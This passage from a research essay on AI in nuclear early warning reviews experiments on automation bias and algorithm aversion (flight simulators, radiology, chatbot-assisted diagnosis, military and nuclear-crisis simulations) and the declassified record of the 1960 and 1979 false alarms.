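Amoroso and colleagues reply that the extra time may not be real. Even a very accurate AI will occasionally report missiles that don't exist, and since one such error could start a nuclear war, people have to check its output. Checking takes longer when the system is opaque. In the formula, the benefit of going from seven minutes to ten disappears if the average time needed rises from 3.5 minutes to five. A claim about faster detection is therefore incomplete without a figure for how long checking takes, though their argument doesn't rule out that AI could save time. AI also can't speed up detection much, because satellites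 already detect a launch almost at once and software can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. Any time AI saves will have to come mostly from the assessment and the briefing, when people are supposed to be thinking.

The most promising uses may be those that help people doubt a warning. NORAD was ready to count a lost sensor as a sign of attack, so software that could tell a broken sensor from a sabotaged one would have been valuable. It would stop some false alarms before they reached the leader, without giving anyone a new reason to believe the others. It could still do harm by dismissing a real attack as a malfunction. The break-even rule leaves out that harm because it counts only mistaken launches.

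Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on how sure it is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The United States has little reason to take such risks. North Korea, or perhaps Pakistan, might have more, because their leaders may fear losing their weapons before they can decide to use them. Leaders in that position may already be inclined to believe a warning, so a real reduction in false alarms would help them more than most. They would also be under the most pressure to install the software before anyone knew whether it reduced false alarms.

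## Why do people over-rely on automated advice?

Whether better warning software lowers the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how much more readily people accept its warnings. Real nuclear alerts are too rare for anyone to measure this change in trust, but psychologists can measure something similar in students, pilots and doctors by planting errors in an automated aid's advice and counting how many people catch them.

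### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and results in detail.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the map and gauges never were. They could check any instruction by looking at another corner of the screen.

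Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Omission errors on the six unannounced events | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Commission errors on the six wrong instructions | 3.9 (65%) | no instructions to follow |
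| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. Only one person in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

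The aided group still scored higher overall, getting about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the events on which the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having if all errors were equally serious, but on these figures it would have done more harm than good if errors on the events where it failed were twice as serious as the others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits, although the participants were students working for course credit, who had less reason than pilots to keep checking the gauges.

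These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Users can underrate a system and still rely on it too much, so Horowitz's worry that people overestimate an algorithm's accuracy covers only part of the problem. Asking officers how much they trust their software would therefore not reveal whether they check it.

### Where the attention goes

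Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, offer a theory that could explain this gap between opinion and behaviour. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People become complacent when they have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. In the flight simulator, the joystick needed constant attention and the aid seemed to be taking care of the gauges. A participant could believe that the aid missed one event in five and still not be looking at the gauge when it missed one.

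Skitka's data don't fit this theory perfectly. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, but they didn't. They also found the work as hard as the unaided students did. The aid may have let their attention drift without freeing it for anything else.

People may not notice that their attention has failed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes went wrong. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were prone to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An officer could therefore honestly report a confirming signal that never appeared.

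Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

A second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, supports this with one exception. Having a partner did not change the number of errors, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. But students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The teaching did not reduce omission errors. That makes sense if attention is the problem, because seeing a wrong instruction can remind a trained person to be suspicious, but there is no such reminder when the aid displays nothing.

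### Why people stop checking

Checking a reliable machine rarely turns up an error. Suppose each check takes three minutes. If the aid is wrong once in 10 times, someone who checks everything will find an error every half hour on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, finding each error will take an average of 50 hours. In most jobs it would then be sensible to check less, but not when a single error could start a war. Even then, the person checking still spends many hours finding nothing. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants, connects automation bias to a general human tendency to save mental effort.

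Some advice is also much harder to check than a gauge. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, contrary to the common view that it occurs only during multitasking. In single tasks, it typically occurred when people had to diagnose something rather than monitor it, and when the advice was difficult to verify. Few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so this is more a pattern across a messy literature than a firm result. It is still worrying for missile warning, because working out whether an infrared track is a missile or a glint of sunlight is a diagnosis, and verifying it may take a second sensor and several minutes.

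The evidence on workload and time pressure is mixed. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that concentrated on health care, lists workload, time pressure and task complexity among the conditions that influence the bias. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with 120 participants, found that interruptions and more complex prescriptions made no difference. Participants acted on wrong alerts at rates of between 52% and 66%, depending on the condition, although correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Reducing interruptions and simplifying the task may therefore not be enough to make people check automated advice.

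Believing that the machine is superior also contributes to over-reliance. Students in the flight simulator who thought the aid made them more accurate tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). So did those who said it let them "off-load responsibility" (0.44 and 0.66). However, they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain what they had just done.

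The UK Post Office scandal shows how strongly an organisation can come to believe that a computer system is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, which was ordinary software rather than AI, and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers had become thieves than that the software was wrong. They were not short of time, and the decisions were grave for the accused. Trust in the software was probably not the only cause, since admitting the fault would have embarrassed the Post Office.

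### Why a reliable aid's failures are harder to catch

People keep checking an aid they have often seen fail. They have less reason to check one they have never seen fail, and each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one looks safer. Romeo and Conti, citing Lyell and Coiera's review, describe the resulting paradox: higher accuracy strengthens trust, which makes automation bias more likely.

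An experiment with mammograms imitated this process on a small scale. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

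| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Because all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the errors.

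The paradox is about what happens when an aid fails. A more reliable aid can still cause fewer errors in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one aid is wrong once in 10 uses and its users catch 90% of its errors, while a better aid is wrong once in 1,000 uses and its users catch only 10%. Each error by the better aid is nine times as likely to get through. But its errors get through only about once in 1,100 uses, compared with once in 100 for the worse aid, so a hospital should choose the better one.

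The choice is harder for missile warning because failures aren't random. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may receive an input unlike anything in its training data and still make confident, wrong predictions, which a busy clinician then doesn't question. A new type of rocket or an unusual pattern of sunlight could be such an input for warning software. Users would trust the software's output because it had been reliable in familiar cases.

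An aid that had been right for 20 years would have been right about some 7,300 days without an attack. Software that reported "no attack" every day, whatever the sensors detected, would have the same record. That record would give officers excellent evidence that the aid raises no alarm on ordinary days, but almost no evidence about whether to believe its first serious alarm. They could easily trust that alarm as much as they trust the daily reports of no attack.

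### Doctors with chatbots

Recent trials have tested whether people who know about AI's weaknesses can resist its bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

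Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the unaltered advice scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Both groups had sound advice on half the cases, so the difference on the other half was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

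*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes an experiment that does make that comparison. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy below the baseline. AI support can still greatly improve accuracy overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87% to 96%, cutting mistakes by more than two-thirds, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the mistakes that remained.

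Better presentation may reduce the bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi and colleagues, reported a trial in June 2026 with 72 AI-trained physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. All received flawed recommendations in three of six cases. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The lights were based on the average rating of three other AI models, so they can help only when those models don't make the same mistake as the chatbot.

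It is unclear whether chatbots cause more automation bias than older aids. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, because fluent, assured language can suggest more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also under-rely on automated advice, gaining little from a system that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians diagnostic cases and let half of them use a chatbot as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

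This looks like algorithm aversion, but they may not have known how to use a chatbot well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment with spoken AI advice, cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI when they are also trained to use it. But the physicians in the trials by Qazi and colleagues had such training and still followed bad advice. Training that makes people more willing to use AI may help them when its advice is good, but it may also make them more likely to follow bad advice.

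People often become averse to automated advice after seeing it make a mistake. Romeo and Conti note that failures, particularly the first one, can sharply reduce trust in a system. If an early-warning aid raised a false alarm in its first month, officers might therefore dismiss its next alarm too quickly, rather than over-rely on it as they might if its record were spotless.

The same person can show both biases. Romeo and Conti describe how people who are confident in their own judgement, but know little about how AI works, may rely too much on a system that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them. In a crisis, a leader who already expected an attack might accept an alarm at once and reject the same system's later report that the alarm was false.

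### Accountability and high stakes

Holding people accountable for the result may not make them check automated advice more carefully. Goddard and colleagues list emphasising accountability among the things that reduce automation bias, but when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, this had no significant effect on how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but perhaps conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, a commander couldn't make other people as careful by giving an order.

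Research on AI hiring tools gave a similar result. BrainFacts reports that reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but showing them several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did. This adds to the case against a single confidence score for missile warnings. It also casts doubt on the idea that people will become careful just because a policy says the decision is theirs.

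Evidence on very high stakes comes from accidents, because no ethical experiment can make participants believe that millions of lives depend on their answer. Two men relaxed while using Tesla's Autopilot, although their own lives were at risk. Kahn and colleagues recount the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, and the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, had tested the system and written that he drove past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

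Driving is a poor model for a president's decision, but a better one for the work of the officers on watch. A driver can forget the danger after an hour of smooth motorway, and the officers dismiss nearly everything they look at. A president who hears that missiles are on the way is unlikely to be thinking about anything else.

### From the laboratory to a launch warning

Experimenters have to make their aids fail often enough to study how people respond. The flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events, the mammography suggestions on 12 of the last 40, and the altered chatbot recommendations on half the cases. Participants therefore encountered several failures in a short time and could become suspicious. An early-warning officer might serve for years without seeing the software make a serious mistake. If reliability makes people complacent, these experiments could understate how poorly such an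 officer would check the software's output.

In other ways, the experiments could overstate how much a leader would over-rely on automated advice. A student who pressed the wrong button lost nothing, and a physician who misdiagnosed a written case harmed no patient. Following the advice was also easy, whereas ordering a nuclear launch would not be. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 65% commission rate from the flight simulator in the break-even rule as the chance that a leader would launch. Nobody knows whether the experiments overstate or understate over-reliance overall.

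The laboratory evidence is more relevant to the officers' part of the job, which is checking what the software reports before anyone wakes the president. That task is closer to the ones in the experiments, and the failure there of some obvious remedies, such as adding a second person or ordering people to verify, should worry anyone who plans to rely on them. The officers' job is harder than the students' in one way, because the students could check the aid against gauges they knew were always right, while an officer would have to check it against a radar that might also be wrong.

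## How do soldiers and players in nuclear simulations respond to AI advice?

Students and doctors often over-rely on automated aids, but a launch warning would reach people the military has selected and trained. Several recent experiments on how soldiers, cadets and civilians respond to AI advice on military tasks produced conflicting results. In some, people deferred to the AI too readily, and in others they trusted it less than a human or ignored it.

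### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. A "team member" then usually offered a second opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

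Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on how much they had heard about AI, used it and programmed, and on two quiz questions. With AI advice, people with no background changed their answers in 20% of rounds. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. They attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who have never dealt with AI may distrust it, while those who have used a few AI products may feel they understand it without having learnt where it fails. Experts know both its uses and its limits.

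These rates understate how often participants yielded when the advice contradicted them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. If participants changed their answers only in those rounds, an overall rate of 25% means that they changed them in about half of those rounds.

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. The 16% appears to be the statistical model's prediction for a perfect background score of 1, which nobody achieved. The highest score was 0.86, for which the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Three-quarters of the 9,016 participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 got full marks on both quiz questions, so the study provides little evidence about experts. It also doesn't show that teaching people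 a little about AI would make them more deferential, because the researchers measured people's background instead of assigning it at random.

Changing an answer is not always a sign of over-reliance. The rates include people who switched to correct advice. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. It is sensible for someone who is mostly guessing to accept a well-tested algorithm's advice, and the participants could not have known that this advice was wrong half the time.

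Participants didn't consistently prefer the AI to the human analyst. They changed their answers more often for the human when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training, perhaps because they thought a half-trained algorithm would make fewer mistakes than a half-trained person.

### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on the same task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, so switching to wrong advice was an avoidable commission error.

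| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

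The second and third rows both measure how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, but they use different denominators. The second row includes all the easier rounds. The AI was right in about half of them, so nobody could make this mistake there, and including them roughly halves the error rate. The third row includes only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's attitudes to AI and background in it. It is more useful for thinking about false alarms because it shows how often people follow an AI that is wrong. On either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

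The real gap may be larger. With two possible answers, wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right. The cadets did much better in practice, so their first answers were probably right more often, giving them more chances to be misled.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They had more background in AI, and West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, so the researchers suggest that training may have helped. But in their own analysis, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in ways the adjustment could not remove. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI tools. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director emailed, and received a small amount of course credit.

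The cadets' trust looked calibrated in one respect. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets had only the description to go on, and the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A misleading claim about testing would therefore have influenced the cadets more than the civilians.

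The measure in the last row of the table is too broad to support the apparent finding that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice. It appears to count every round in which the AI was right and the participant kept the same answer, even if that answer was already correct and the AI had agreed with it. The number of rounds in the analysis is about what one would expect if the researchers had included these cases. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

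The experiment did not measure omission errors at all, because participants who received no advice simply gave one answer and moved on.

### Soldiers who trusted the AI less

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky found that soldiers can be warier of an AI than of a person. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested how it affected decisions to strike. Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

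Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming that commanders will rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

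If people approve fewer strikes when an AI recommends them than when a person does, that suggests they are more cautious about AI, but it doesn't show how often they would catch a wrong recommendation. Suppose, hypothetically, that soldiers approve 60% of mistaken strikes recommended by an AI and 70% of those recommended by an officer. They would be more averse to the AI's advice than to the officer's, but would still approve most of the AI's mistakes.

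The result also seems at odds with the press report, mentioned earlier, that Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* considers the initial reporting probably wrong on this point. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, it attributes the way the system was used to the levels of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If that is right, commanders made the important decision before any reviewer looked at a target. Even a reviewer with perfectly calibrated trust would approve many wrong targets if commanders accepted a low level of confidence.

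*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that AI advice, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on whether trainee officers correctly decided when to shoot. The 81 trainees, from the Australian Defence Force Academy, watched short videos in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol. In each video a stranger appeared with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels that looked like the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

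The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The researchers also suggest that people prefer to trust their own eyes, though the trainees often misjudged what they saw. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, as seems likely, they imply that in one set of clear clips the trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. At that rate, they were shooting most of the people with cameras and could have benefited from help.

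With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of correct labels in those same clips was zero, but the margin of error ranges from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a third to raising them by about half. The experiment is also weak evidence about presidents, who cannot see a missile for themselves.

### What senior officers say they trust

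*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers about their trust in AI, but did not test whether they would follow its advice. The officers were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and the military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. In October 2023, they read descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy, how much control humans had over it, who regulated it and how many civilians died.

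Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust fell to 0.47 for technologies that caused the most civilian deaths. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. Trust also rose with accuracy, from 0.59 at the lowest level to 0.70 at the highest, and officers trusted AI more under international regulation than under none. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no significant difference, which slightly eases the worry that competition will make officers less critical.

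One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But such attitudes may not predict behaviour. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Officers may behave similarly. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers who approve of these technologies do not always trust them. An officer who distrusts a warning system may still have to use it because the military has no other.

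Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated battlefield technologies, such as AI for strikes or intelligence collection. They did not consider AI that advises a leader on whether to go to war, let alone whether to launch nuclear weapons. Lushenko argues that similar considerations would apply at every level, but suggests that researchers who doubt this could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. The survey also couldn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

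### A simulated crisis with North Korea

The experiment closest to a launch decision is Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis at Brown University. It compared how humans and language models behave in nuclear command and control, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile by IAPS, the think tank where Burga became a fellow. The human part had 113 participants.

Each participant faced five crises between the United States and North Korea. In every crisis they saw 25 early-warning indicators, some alarming (such as a sudden silence in North Korean communications) and some not. They had one minute and 45 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

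Burga randomly divided them into three groups, one of which had no AI. The other two saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear-security data, but that Burga had manipulated. The AI did well in all four early crises for one of these groups, but for the other it failed once, giving an unreasonably high risk for a clearly low-risk crisis.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators were fairly calm, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of an attack and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Burga reports the results as percentages, and the group sizes in this table are the only ones that fit those percentages and add up to 113.

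| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI that had been right four times | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

People with the apparently reliable AI were more than three times as likely to start a nuclear war as people without it. The AI used the same 25 indicators that they could see, so they had more chance to check its assessment than a president would have with a system that draws on thousands of signals. But the sample was small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

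Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61%. The AI's estimate was 67%, just above that threshold, and participants with the reliable AI raised their own estimates substantially. Many of those who launched may therefore have believed the AI about the threat and then applied their usual threshold, rather than simply obeying its recommendation. The AI gave its estimate and recommendation together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the estimate led people to launch, forbidding an AI to recommend a launch would not help much, because the leader would still hear the estimate.

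The participants' average age was 27, and 68% said they had no significant relevant expertise. Only 7% said they knew much about nuclear security, and 9% had a military affiliation. They knew that no one would die, and they were deciding whether to strike first, not whether to respond to a warning of incoming missiles.

The experiment also had no group with a human adviser. People might have been just as willing to launch if a general had told them that the chance of an attack was 67%. In that case the problem would be deference to confident advisers of any kind, and presidents had such advisers long before AI. The results also can't be put into the break-even rule as a 3.6-fold rise in the chance that a leader accepts a false alarm, because Burga's group without AI did not receive a false alarm.

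### What seeing the AI fail teaches

One failure in training was enough to bring launches back to the level of the group without AI and to stop the AI from significantly raising people's estimates of the risk. This is the most hopeful result in the experiment, because a military could easily do the same by including some convincing false alarms in its exercises.

What the participants learned is less certain. They may have begun to check the AI's assessment against the indicators, as a trainer would want, or they may have decided the AI was useless and stopped listening to it. Both would lead to the same choice in the fifth crisis, because the AI was wrong. To tell them apart, Burga would have needed another crisis in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that people were likely to miss. Only participants who had learned to check the AI would take that warning seriously.

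There is some reason to suspect aversion. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate for short records, puts the chance of another success at the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. By this rule, an AI that has been right four times out of four has a 5 in 6 chance of being right next time, and one that has been right three times out of four has a 4 in 6 chance. The difference is fairly small, but people who had seen the failure behaved almost as though they had no AI. On the other hand, they had just seen it overstate the risk in a calm crisis, and now it seemed to be doing so again, so it was sensible to give that failure more weight than the rule does.

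The lesson was probably easier to apply because the two situations were similar and only minutes apart. A watch officer might see a simulated failure in March and face a different kind of failure in November, after months of correct reports. Burga's experiment can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it carries over to unfamiliar errors. Training could also teach officers to distrust the AI more than they should, for example if it failed in a quarter of all exercises but almost never in service.

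### Would training, rank or high stakes protect a leader?

Experience of a particular failure seems to help more than general knowledge of AI. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still followed a chatbot's bad advice, and background in AI didn't explain the cadets' better results. But Burga's participants resisted a false alarm after seeing one much like it, and Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias. These studies are too different for a firm comparison, but the pattern makes sense because a person who knows what a bad recommendation looks like can watch for one.

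Any benefit from training would reach the officers on watch more easily than the president, who need not have served in the military or studied AI. A president who occasionally used a chatbot and had attended a few briefings could easily be in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people deferred most. This is speculative, since the curve comes from members of the public identifying aircraft, a task Horowitz and Kahn chose partly because fairly junior personnel would do it, rather than White House officials.

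There is even less evidence about rank. None of these experiments tested generals, ministers or heads of state, and Lushenko found only limited differences in trust between officers of different ranks. Senior people have more experience, but experience helped radiologists only partly, even though they could check their judgements against thousands of real cases, which no general has been able to do for nuclear attacks.

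The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on the AI when many civilians could die, so a president who knew that an order would kill millions might demand far more evidence than Burga's players did. But in an ordinary targeting decision, the cautious choice is usually clear: a commander who has doubts can hold fire and perhaps strike later. A president who fears losing the land-based missiles may see danger in both launching and waiting. Fear could therefore lead one leader to reject the warning and another to accept it.

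Finally, the Israeli personnel knew that their information came from an AI. A president would probably hear the warning from a general, who might say "we assess with high confidence" that an attack is under way without mentioning that the confidence came from software. The president would then judge the warning as a human assessment, so any instinctive distrust of machines would not make the president more skeptical of it.

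## What happened when warning systems and automated weapons were wrong?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems reported attacks that were not happening, and the people who received the warnings had only minutes to work out why. Declassified documents and official inquiries describe what those people could see, and they contradict parts of several famous stories about these false alarms.

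### The moon over Greenland

In October 1960, a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. People quickly understood the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A real attack would have given them about fifteen minutes' warning. The United States had no infrared warning satellites in service to check the radar's report against. In the usual telling, officers doubted the report because they knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

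A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, compared with a few hundredths of a second for a missile within range. A computer can easily reject such late echoes, but only after someone realizes that the moon can produce them.

### The "training tape" of 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The display appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

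Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that sensor data contradicted NORAD's display. The display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected nothing. The infrared satellites were also working and showed no launches. The officers could see this because some sensors sent data directly to them as well as to NORAD. They held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president, and rejected the warning in less than six minutes. An Air Force chronology, *November 9, 1979*, records that eight minutes passed before NORAD expressed confidence that there was no attack.

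Brown's memo to Carter says that no nuclear forces raised their alert level during the false alarm. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but the memo was top secret and admitted mistakes over both the fighters and the command post. The popular version is more frightening. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a technician putting a training tape into a NORAD computer, after which missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that leaders "decided against retaliation", but the conference at which they would have considered it never took place.

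The National Security Archive calls the story about the tape a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that testers could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was told there was no money. After the incident it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

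On Brown's account, the sensors' own data exposed the error. This conflicts with Lin's argument, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, that an AI would have been fooled because only someone who looked outside the sensor data could have exposed it. An AI that received the direct feeds would have had the same evidence as the officers and might have spotted the contradiction sooner, but one that received only NORAD's processed data would have had no way to detect the error.

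So Lin's argument holds for an AI in one position in the network but probably not in another. It would hold for every position if someone fed a simulated attack in at the sensors, as a designer who wanted a fully realistic test might well do.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

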